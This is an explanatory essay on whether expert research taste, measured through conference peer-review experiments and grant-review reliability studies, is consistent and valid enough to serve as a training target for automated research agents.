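# Is human research taste reliable enough to serve as a target for automated scientists?

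## What is research taste, and how could an AI be trained on it?

Research taste is the ability to judge, before seeing the results, which questions, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing. Scientists use it to explain why one researcher's projects tend to succeed while an equally skilled colleague's do not. In the past few years, companies and universities have built automated research agents, AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret results with little human help. These agents have to choose what to work on, and one proposal is to train them on the choices experts would make. How well this could work depends on how good the experts' judgement is. People have measured that for years, mostly for other purposes such as running conferences and awarding grants.

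Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, give an example from a real project. A team had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to build agents that search biomedical papers for answers to scientific questions, and the agents had beaten a standard retrieval method. As a next step, the team recommended giving the agents tools that working scientists use, such as following citations from paper to paper and checking how reliable a source is. Trehan and Chopra paired this with an alternative from a similar paper, which was to let human specialists approve, revise or redirect the agents' decisions. Both experiments are sensible, and the results so far don't show which would be more useful. Trehan and Chopra put 23 pairs of this kind to ten people, who sided with the original team in 58 of 95 definite answers,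 or 61%, where chance would give 50%. The pilot was small, and the original team may have been wrong.

Research taste includes strategic taste, which concerns which problem to take on, and tactical taste, which concerns how to work on it, such as which experiment to run, when to give up on an approach, and how to interpret an odd result. Researchers often see the result of a tactical choice within hours or days, when the experiment finishes. A strategic choice can take years to prove good or bad, and researchers rarely find out what the problems they neglected would have yielded. Both people and machines therefore get much more feedback on tactics than on strategy.

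AI systems are also further along at choosing experiments for a set problem than at choosing what to research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) fixed eight AI research problems and had either a model or a human expert choose the experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. They estimate that the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But every problem came with a quick, clean score, and they did not test the choice of problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers the wider question of what to propose in a whole field. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that human communities went on to publish, and places the agents well below the human level. That comparison rewards proposals for resembling what people did, which is not quite the same as merit.

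A second distinction is between judging ideas and producing them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as a good judge if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the greater expected long-run citations. A model is good at producing ideas if the ones it proposes have high expected citations. A model can be decent at one and poor at the other. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and collected 415 small follow-up experiments that they proposed. A panel of AI systems rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Each agent also ranked its own five proposals before anyone ran them. Its first choice matched the panel's favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than picking the experiment the agent had written down first.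 Because the panel was made up of AI systems, this is weak evidence about the experiments' value. Still, a good outside judge would help an agent that proposes many worthwhile experiments but cannot tell which to run first.

Research taste is a pressing question in late 2026 because agents now do the rest of research so well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar situation. The company tests each new model on speeding up a piece of training code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster,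 while by April 2026 an Anthropic model had made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic's models still have large gaps in choosing goals, although the company reports progress in their suggestions for the next step in a stalled investigation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and, as Kanke notes, found no evidence that any of the companies relied on them to set research agendas.

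Many scientists outside the AI companies also report a growing backlog of untested ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey may include too many heavy users of AI, because it recruited through online panels. A growing backlog is direct evidence that testing capacity is short, and doesn't prove that taste is scarce. But when a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, every poor choice takes a place that could have gone to a better idea. Scientists already delegate some of these choices to AI. *Science at the Frontier*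 (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academics exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, though they usually bring their own question when they want to work one out in detail.

### From a judgement to a target

A target is the quantity that training or selection pushes an agent to increase. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria that experts agree on, so developers can use success itself as the target, such as whether a program passes its tests. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Choosing a research question is one of the fuzziest tasks, and the outcome that might show whether the choice was good is years away, so developers rely on human judgement instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. They say that human judgement has to serve as the answer key for the work that is hardest to verify.

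The procedure is the one that AI companies use to make chatbots helpful, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps.

1. Experts compare proposals. Each expert sees two and says which is more worth pursuing. Most people find this easier than giving marks out of ten. The drawback is cost. The benchmark that Baig and colleagues built from experts' scores holds 92 pairs, whereas Tong and colleagues, who let citation counts stand in for expert verdicts, could assemble 720,341.

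2. Developers train a learned judge, a model that predicts the verdicts. In the most common version the judge gives each proposal a score *s*, and the predicted chance that an expert prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the judge until its predictions fit the recorded verdicts as well as possible. If experts split 60 to 40 over a pair, the best-fitting lead is only about 0.4, so disagreement among the experts turns into a small difference in score.

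3. Developers point the agent at the score. The agent writes several proposals in answer to the same prompt, the judge rates them, and training makes proposals like the winners more likely next time. Tong and colleagues ran this as a tournament in which the reward for an idea was the share of its rivals that it beat. A simpler method leaves the agent as it is: let it write a hundred proposals, and run the one that the judge rates highest.

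The whole attraction of the judge is that, once it exists, experts no longer need to review proposals. But the agent then works towards a copy of the experts' verdicts, so it is affected by both the experts' own mistakes and any errors in the copy.

### Agreement and correctness

Verdicts can fail in two ways. Reliability is how far independent judges of the same work give the same verdict. Validity is how far a verdict tracks what it is meant to measure, such as the later value of the work. A simple model of review scores helps to keep the two apart. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted it to about 6,000 scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose programme they had chaired:

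score = quality + reviewer offset + residual

Quality here is the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share. The offset is how harshly or generously a reviewer scores papers in general. The residual is the rest of the score, which reflects one reviewer's particular opinion of that paper and may come from different expertise, a different perspective or a careless reading. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much each part contributes to the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean). Quality contributed 1.28, offsets 0.24 and residuals 1.27.

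The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works judged. It is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when their scores have nothing in common. For the raw NeurIPS scores, it is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. If the organisers correct for harsh and lenient reviewers, the offset drops out and the ICC rises to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Half of the variation in corrected scores is therefore opinion that other reviewers do not share. Suppose two reviewers each pick the better of the same two randomly chosen papers. With an ICC of 0.50, they will pick the same paper about two times in three, if the parts of the score follow bell curves, as the model assumes.

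Comparisons also cancel offsets, because a harsh rater is harsh to both papers. How much this matters depends on what people are judging. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applies the same model to ratings of reviews. For most groups of raters, the offset variance was roughly 0.45 times the quality variance, compared with 0.19 times for the NeurIPS papers.

The residuals are a bigger problem than the offsets, but averaging helps. Noise means differences between verdicts on the same work that cancel out when many independent verdicts are averaged. With *k* reviewers the quality part of the average stays as it was, while the variance of the noise falls to one *k*-th. If a single judge has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

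k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.5 and three reviewers, this is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Ten reviewers would bring it to 0.91. A learned judge already does some of this averaging, since training fits a single scoring rule to the verdicts of many people. Whoever trains the judge can therefore reduce most of the remaining noise by collecting more verdicts, provided that the experts really are independent. But if a dissenting reviewer was the one who understood the paper, averaging lets the others outvote that reviewer, and the formula doesn't account for this loss.

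Shared bias is an error that most judges make in the same direction, so averaging their judgments doesn't remove it. In the score model, it is part of the quality term, because quality there means only what reviewers have in common. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that would agree perfectly but make worthless decisions, because both accept papers based on how many references they list.

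Averaging reviewers' scores cannot remove a bias that they all share, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of the 1.28 reflects the real value of the papers and the other half reflects a fashion, unrelated to value, that all the reviewers follow. One reviewer's corrected scores would then correlate with real value at 0.50. The average of a thousand reviewers would correlate at 0.71, and another thousand would add almost nothing. The ICC would be 0.50 with or without the fashion, so a study of agreement alone cannot detect the problem. An agent trained on these verdicts would learn to follow the fashion.

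Disagreement between review committees can even be useful. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if errors are inevitable, varied errors at least keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. A paper that one committee misjudges can be submitted to another. But if the same learned judge evaluates the work of many agents, an idea that it underrates can't be taken to another judge.

Measuring validity means comparing judges' verdicts with later outcomes, which are easiest to find for the work the judges accepted. This creates a problem called range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because only a narrow band of cases is examined. NeurIPS accepted about 23% of submissions in 2014. If acceptance went strictly by score, and scores followed a bell curve, the accepted papers' scores would be only about half as spread out as those of all submissions. A correlation of 0.5 between score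 and later value across all submissions would then shrink to about 0.27 among the accepted papers, even though the reviewers' judgment was no worse. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers. Anyone who had looked only at the accepted papers would have concluded that scores did not predict impact.

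The case for training agents on expert taste depends on whether experts agree and whether they are right. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the other.

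## How often do reviewers agree about finished papers?

The most direct way to measure reliability is to have two groups of experts judge the same work independently. NeurIPS has done this twice, each time with about a tenth of its submissions. Its reviewers had an easier task than someone deciding what to research, because they could read the results. They also judged things that have little to do with research taste, such as whether a proof was correct or the writing was clear. Some of their agreement must have come from those, so agreement about the ideas alone may well be lower.

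### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two committees, mostly by chance but with some adjustment so that each had experts in every area. Both committees reviewed all 170 papers, without knowing which of their papers were in the experiment. Four papers dropped out, and the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the remaining 166, or 26%.

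Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, pointed out that most people misread the figure. NeurIPS rejects about three papers in four, so two committees that chose papers at random would still agree about most of them, because both would reject them. The flip rate, the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would reject, is more informative. Price calculated a flip rate of 57% from the conference's target acceptance rate of 22.5%, when most people expected something like 30%. The committees actually accepted more papers than their target, 44 and 43, with 22 in common, which brings the flip rate down to 49%.

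*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, to 9,122, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had got worse. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers and its own area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. The table compares both experiments with a lottery in which each committee accepts as many papers as it actually did, but picks them at random.

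| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement in a lottery | 39% | 35% |
| Flip rate | 49% | 51% |
| Flip rate in a lottery | 74% | 77% |

In both years the committees disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have under the lottery. The 2021 experiment found no sign that growth had made decisions more arbitrary, but the 166 papers from 2014 are too few to detect a modest change. The true rate of disagreement that year could have been from 19% to 33%. Rejections were more stable than acceptances. When one committee rejected a paper in 2014, the other also rejected it about 82% of the time. Under a lottery the figure would have been 74%, so much of that stability comes from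 the low acceptance rate.

### Picking the best papers

An agent that can run only one or two of its ideas needs a judge that can recognise the best, which is harder than finding enough good papers to fill a conference programme. NeurIPS committees make a similarly narrow choice when they pick a few accepted papers for an oral presentation or a shorter "spotlight". In 2021, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and only three papers were picked by both for either kind of presentation. The overlap could never have been large, because these slots go to just a few per cent of submissions. Still, if each committee had picked 3% of the papers, or 26, at random, they would have had about one in common.

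Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose that the committees' average scores follow bell curves, and that each committee accepts the papers with the highest averages. In 2021, the two committees' averages correlated at 0.586, and the committees accepted an average of about 23% of the papers in the experiment (the whole conference accepted 26%). These figures give a flip rate of 49%, close to the actual 51%. The other rows below change only the acceptance rate.

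| Share of papers accepted | Calculated flip rate | Flip rate in a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 23% | 49% | 77% |
| 5% | 70% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% | 99% |

A paper gets a very high average score partly because it is good and partly because it happened to go to reviewers who liked it. A paper needs more of that luck to meet a higher cutoff.

This is a problem for an agent that writes a hundred proposals and runs the one its judge scores highest. If the judge were as reliable as a NeurIPS committee, a second, equally reliable judge would place the winner in its own top 1% only about 18% of the time, though that is still eighteen times better than chance. On the quality that the committees' scores have in common, the winner would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.5 for the best of the hundred. So a noisy committee can be a useful filter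 even though it usually fails to find the best idea.

The flip rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers can recognise poor papers or excellent ones. Price found that the 2014 result could have arisen in either case. Perhaps half the submissions were so poor that both committees rejected them, and chance decided the rest. Or perhaps 7% were so good that both committees accepted them, and chance decided the other 93%. Judges who recognise only poor papers could stop an agent from wasting its time, but directing it to the best ideas would take judges who recognise excellent ones. In 2021, the two committees chose only three of the same papers for talks. That counts against the 7% scenario, in which both committees would have seen about 60 of the 882 papers as outstanding. It doesn't rule the scenario out, because a committee can think a paper excellent and still give the talk to another one.

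### Are the disagreements only about borderline papers?

Some of this disagreement may hardly matter, because many papers are close to the acceptance line. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed area chairs, 48% of the answers were "borderline". Counting borderline papers as consistent lowers the disagreement from 23% to 16%.

This correction is fair for a conference, but it doesn't account for all the disagreement. The 16% can't be compared with the lottery's 35%, because the same allowance would also lower the lottery's figure. Even after the correction, the committees clearly differed on about 140 papers. The correlation between their scores, which doesn't depend on an acceptance line, was only 0.586. If borderline papers explained all the disagreement, the committees should also have agreed much more than they did about which papers deserved a talk, since those papers are supposed to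 be far above the line.

Borderline cases also matter more to an agent than to a conference, because most of an agent's choices are close once it has discarded its weak proposals. These choices matter unless the remaining proposals are equally good, and reviewers' inability to tell two papers apart doesn't show that the papers are equally valuable.

### Why committees agree less than their reviewers' scores suggest

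Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores implies that a single corrected review had a reliability of 0.50. At that reliability, the average scores from two separate groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. For the papers that two committees reviewed, Cortes and Lawrence observed a correlation of about 0.55.

The correlation of 0.75 was calculated from assumptions, some of which are probably wrong. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.75 and the observed 0.55, since with 166 papers the margin of error runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.65. If the correlation had been 0.75, the flip rate in 2014 would have been about 36%, close to what people had guessed before they saw the results.

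Harsh and lenient reviewers can't be the main reason, because the formula gives 0.72 even without any correction for them. NeurIPS has also corrected for them since at least 2002, according to *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), and area chairs see the corrected scores next to the original ones. The correction is rough because most reviewers handle only about four papers.

A more likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee are not independent. The scores in the 2014 analysis date from early September, after the authors had replied to their reviews and the committees had discussed the papers. If three reviewers agree on a 7 after discussion, the model counts their agreement as evidence of the paper's quality, even though another three might have agreed on a 5. A paper's reviewers may also think alike from the start, for instance because they work in the same subfield. The model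 can't distinguish either kind of agreement from quality without a second committee's scores for comparison.

Applying the formula in reverse to 0.55 gives a single review a reliability of about 0.29. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, did the same calculation for the 2021 experiment and got 0.26 if each paper had four reviewers, or 0.32 if each had three. Both experiments therefore point to a figure near 0.3, which is probably a better guide than 0.50 for anyone planning to train a judge on the verdicts of experts working alone. At 0.3, two reviewers choosing between the same two random papers will agree only about 60% of the time, compared with about 67% at 0.50. To get an average with a reliability of 0.75, a developer would need seven reviewers per paper instead of three.

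### An estimate from nine years of ICLR

Experiments like the ones at NeurIPS take a lot of extra work, because hundreds of papers need a second set of reviewers. In October 2026, Huang tried to get the same information from the published reviews and decisions of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

For each year, Huang first estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers. The papers accounted for between 38% and 58%. Huang then fitted a rule that predicts ICLR's decision on a paper from the average and spread of its scores. Finally, Huang simulated two new sets of scores for every paper, applied the rule to each set, and counted how often the two decisions differed. With ICLR's typical number of reviewers for each year, the decisions differed for 20% to 25%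 of papers.

Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS results before relying on it. The 2021 experiment allows the sharper test. Its committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding the 118 of 882 that authors withdrew before a decision. NeurIPS papers usually seem to have had four reviewers that year, although Huang had to infer this from an incomplete public copy of the reviews. With four reviewers, the method gives a disagreement rate of 21.9%, which is too far below the actual rate to be explained by chance. With three, it gives 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. The simulated committees are therefore somewhat too consistent, and their scores also correlate too strongly, at 0.67 with four reviewers.

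Discussion is again a plausible explanation for the gap, since ICLR publishes only the final scores. Another is that the simulated area chairs follow the rule exactly, while real ones sometimes go against the scores. When Huang added as much randomness to the simulated decisions as the data allow, the figure rose to 25.7%, which would be enough to close the gap.

The comparison with the NeurIPS experiment can show that reviewers are not highly consistent, but it can't rule out that they are much noisier than the ICLR scores suggest. Huang replaced the estimated share of variation that comes from the papers with other values. A share of 70% gave a disagreement of 11.5%, which the experiment clearly contradicts, but a share of only 20% gave 25.6%, which fits it well.

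It is hard to tell whether decisions have become more arbitrary over the nine years, even though submissions grew 24-fold. If two reviewers had judged each paper throughout, the estimated disagreement would have risen by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two thirds of that rise comes from authors increasingly withdrawing badly reviewed papers before the decision. Withdrawn papers went from none of the 2017 data to a quarter in 2025. Any committee would have rejected most of them, so the remaining papers are harder to agree about. With the withdrawn papers included, the rise is 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from no change. ICLR also went from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021, which made decisions more consistent. Huang found no reliable trend at the numbers of reviewers actually used, though nine yearly figures could only have revealed a fairly steep one.

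A rating scale with few options can make experts appear to agree more than they do. In 2020, ICLR reviewers had only four possible scores, and for 24% of papers they all gave the same one, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. Much of this apparent agreement came from the lack of options. The four-point scale also loses information. When Huang converted the ten-point scores of 2021 to it, the estimate of the papers' share lost about two fifths of its precision.

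### Would better reviewers agree more?

Conference reviewers are unpaid and busy, and they often get papers outside their specialty. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, argue that a shortage of qualified reviewers and a lack of reward for effort could explain much of the noise in reviews. They propose rewarding reviewers with credits that they could use to have their own papers reviewed. Reviewers' scores in 2014 still correlated moderately with each other and with later citations, and Srinivasan and Morgenstern think better incentives could improve on that. If they are right, well-paid experts who take their time over research proposals might agree much more often than conference reviewers do.

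Even co-authors often disagree about which of their joint papers is better. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022) asked everyone with more than one submission to NeurIPS 2021 to rank their own papers by scientific contribution, without discussing the answers with their co-authors. In 1,357 cases, two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers. Excluding ties, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher in 34% of cases.

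Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer does, so carelessness and lack of expertise can hardly explain their disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible, to rank papers objectively, and they question models of peer review that assume each paper has a true quality. The survey is not strong enough to support this, because only about 36% of the requested rankings came in, two papers by the same people may be closer in quality than two random submissions, and co-authors may favour the paper they did more work on. In the bell-curve model, agreement 68% of the time corresponds to a reliability of about 0.54, well above the 0.3 or so for conference reviewers. The comparison is rough because the two groups did not judge comparable pairs, but it fits the idea that knowledge and effort help and still leave a lot of disagreement.

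Authors' rankings of their own papers can be useful even when authors disagree with one another. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions, 2,592 in total. Wharton's *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review* reports that these rankings identified influential work more reliably than the reviewers' scores did. The form of the question seems to matter, since an author who ranks papers can't call all of them excellent. When Rastogi and colleagues instead asked authors for the chance that each paper would be accepted, the median answer was 70%, although the conference accepted only about 26%. Above 35%, the answers bore no relation to whether the papers were accepted.

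## How noisy are grant scores, and do they predict results?

Reviewing grants is much closer to exercising research taste than reviewing conference papers is. Grant reviewers read a plan for work that hasn't been done and have to guess whether the question matters, the method will work and the results will be worth the money. An expert who rates an agent's research proposals has to make the same guesses.

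Grant scores reflect more than research taste, because reviewers also rate the applicant, the laboratory and often the budget. Agreement about who is a good scientist doesn't help an agent choose among its own ideas. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, looked at these judgements separately. They recruited 412 scientists to review 48 applications for R01 grants, the main type of project grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each application had about 26 reviewers, who scored its overall impact and five separate criteria.

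Forscher and colleagues report reliability for groups of reviewers. Converting their figures to a single review with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.08 for overall impact, 0.12 for the quality of the investigator and 0.05 for significance, which is roughly how much the project matters. Significance is the criterion closest to strategic taste, so these numbers are discouraging. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agree more about investigators because they can count publications and past grants. Counting these would make reviewers agree whether or not it identifies the best scientists.

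These figures are also unusually low. Most other studies put the reliability of a single grant review between about 0.2 and 0.4, and researchers disagree about why the results vary so much.

### How much do grant reviewers agree?

In 1981 Cole, Cole and Simon ran an early counterpart of the NeurIPS experiments, sending 150 US National Science Foundation proposals to a new set of reviewers. They concluded that funding depended heavily on which reviewers a proposal happened to get. They attributed the disagreement partly to the difficulty of turning an opinion into a score and partly to real differences over what good science is, as reported in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016).

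*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study, which analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews collected from four Norwegian funders. A single review had an ICC of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Applications typically had three to five reviews, and the ICC of the average score was 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The paper cites similar earlier figures for single reviews: 0.17 to 0.37 at the National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund, and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had tried to raise agreement.

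These figures are close to or slightly below the roughly 0.3 for a single NeurIPS review. So grant reviewers, who can't see any results, don't seem to agree much less than paper reviewers, who can. But grant reviewers usually know who the applicant is, and agreement about reputations may partly make up for having no results to judge.

Hesselberg and colleagues also studied where the disagreement comes from. They measured how far each review's score was from the application's average, then split the variation in that distance by source. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation and differences between applications for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was residual, which includes how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Most of the rest came from differences between funders, nearly all of it due to one small funder with twelve reviewers.

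These percentages are shares of the disagreement among reviewers. The 24.1% means that some applications divide reviewers more than others do. It is not the share of the variation in scores that applications account for, which the ICC measures.

The 3.1% alone doesn't show that harshness is unimportant, because a harsh reviewer and an equally lenient one can be the same distance from the average. But Hesselberg and colleagues also adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove harshness and leniency, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Asking experts to compare two proposals cancels harshness too, so it would do little to make them agree.

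Reviewers' scores differ partly because reviewers want different things from a proposal. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed people who review for French hospital research grants. Of 34 reviewers, 12 considered originality the most important criterion, 10 methodology and 4 feasibility, while others weighted every criterion equally. Two reviewers with different priorities could agree on every fact about a proposal and still score it differently. A learned judge that averages their scores will apply a compromise between their priorities that perhaps none of them would choose.

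Choosing reviewers who know the subject better may not help. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. They may have judged more complex applications, and agreement might be a poor sign of quality if non-specialists miss the same flaws. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than other panel members. That fits the idea that effort helps, though the gain is small. Trials of reviewer training have so far found no clearly effective method.

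### Can reviewers really have nothing in common?

One widely cited result is much worse than any of the Norwegian figures. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a process closely modeled on the NIH's. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. The estimated ICC was zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14.

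Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this result is weak evidence about grant review as a whole. All 25 applications had won funding on the first or second attempt, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Range restriction lowers an ICC as well as a correlation. If a study includes only strong applications, the variance between applications shrinks, but reviewers can disagree about each one as much as before. The ICC then falls towards zero even if the reviewers are no worse.

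Erosheva and colleagues measured the reliability of review scores for 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality. A single review had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had 0.61. When they ranked the applications by average score and dropped about the worst third, the estimated reliability was zero. The same thing happened with 72 applications reviewed for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, where a single review had a reliability of 0.37 across the full range.

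The usual method of estimation adds to the problem. It calculates the variance between applications as

(M_B − M_W) / n

where *n* is the number of reviews per application, M_W is the variance between reviews of the same application, and M_B is *n* times the variance of the applications' average scores. If reviewers were scoring at random, M_B and M_W would be about equal. When M_B happens to be smaller, the formula gives a negative number and the method reports exactly zero. With two or three reviews per application, this can easily happen even though the true variance is positive.

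Both points are correct, but the demonstration exaggerates how much range restriction could have affected Pier and colleagues' result. Erosheva and colleagues selected applications by the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which almost automatically removes differences between the applications' average scores. In Pier and colleagues' study, the NIH had selected the applications using different reviewers. Suppose that three independent reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.34, pick the top 18% of applications by average score. If scores follow bell curves, the reliability of a new review of those applications would fall to about 0.21. This rough estimate is still above the upper limit of 0.14.

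The study by Forscher and colleagues also suggests that range restriction doesn't fully explain the low reliability of scores. All their applications eventually won funding, but half were early versions that the NIH had turned down. On the NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, the successful half had averaged 1.9 and the others 3.9. Despite that gap, a single review had a reliability of only 0.08, an estimate based on about 26 reviewers per application rather than two or three.

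Reviewers may have agreed less in Forscher and colleagues' study than in real NIH reviews, where the figure is 0.34, because the study replaced applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers couldn't recognise anyone. Volunteers in a study may also take less care than members of a real panel. No study has separated these two explanations. If reputation raises the figure in real reviews, the lower figure may be a better guide to how far experts would agree about an agent's proposals.

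Erosheva and colleagues are right that poor agreement about a selected group of proposals doesn't make grant review arbitrary. But once an agent has discarded its weak proposals, the rest are also a selected group, so experts will agree less about them than about a full range.

### High agreement in the Marie Curie programme

The Marie Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and mobility in the European Union, appears to be an exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three raters independently scored each proposal from 0 to 100, then met to agree a final score. For the median proposal, the raters' scores were on average 5.4 points from their mean. The ICC was 0.67, and Pina and colleagues concluded that agreement was high. The final scores correlated at 0.96 with the averages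 of the independent scores.

The deviation of 5.4 points is small partly because most proposals got similar marks. Final scores averaged about 80, with a standard deviation of 11. If raters had ignored the proposals but produced scores with the same spread, the median deviation would still have been only about 9 points, assuming bell curves. The same problem appears in the Norwegian data. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers, at 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its reviewers gave similar scores to almost every proposal.

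The ICC of 0.67 almost certainly refers to the average of three raters. Different raters' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Pina and colleagues also published the correlations between criteria, and combining them all gives a correlation of about 0.39 between two raters' overall scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters would have a reliability of 0.66, close to the reported 0.67. So a single Marie Curie review has a reliability of about 0.4, which is around the top of the usual range.

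| Study | Applications | Range of quality | One review | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pina and colleagues, Marie Curie | 24,897 | Full | about 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076 | Full | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues, Norway | 24,690 | Full | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Gallo and colleagues, US biomedical programme | 725 | Full | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Forscher and colleagues, NIH | 48 | Eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.20 |
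| Pier and colleagues, NIH | 25 | Eventually funded | 0 | 0 |

The averages in the last column come from two to five reviews, so they are harder to compare than the figures for one review.

Pina and colleagues also found that raters mostly scored their overall impression, whichever criterion the form asked about. One rater's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, far more strongly than two raters' scores on the same criterion. If a developer asks experts to score originality, feasibility and importance separately, each expert's three scores may therefore mostly reflect a single overall opinion.

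### Do reviewers agree more about weak proposals?

Price's question about NeurIPS, whether reviewers can recognise excellent work or only poor work, also applies to grants. Figures from Gallo and colleagues' study of 725 biomedical applications seem to answer it. Two reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) without discussing it. Gallo and colleagues called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, an arbitrary cutoff that 15% of applications met. Both reviewers' scores fell on the same side of the cutoff for about 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Pairs with more expertise in the subject agreed no more often than pairs with less.

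Much of the difference between reviewers' agreement on bad proposals and on good ones comes from where the cutoff for a good score was set, so it is weak evidence that experts can recognise only the bad ones. The percentages imply that an individual reviewer rated about 18% of applications better than 2.0. If two reviewers scored independently, both would have done so for about 3% of applications, and the actual pairs did so for about 5%. Reviewers therefore had some agreement about which applications were the best, but with such a strict cutoff, even reviewers who agreed moderately well would often have disagreed about which applications belonged in the top group.

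The scores themselves show the opposite pattern. They differed between reviewers by about one point on average for the poorer applications and about 0.6 for the top ones. Pina and colleagues also found more disagreement about proposals with low scores. Part of the reason is that the poorer applications in the American data could score anywhere from 2 to 5, which left more room to disagree. Two reviewers can also agree that a proposal should fail but disagree about how bad it is. That kind of disagreement does little harm to an agent that only needs to discard weak ideas.

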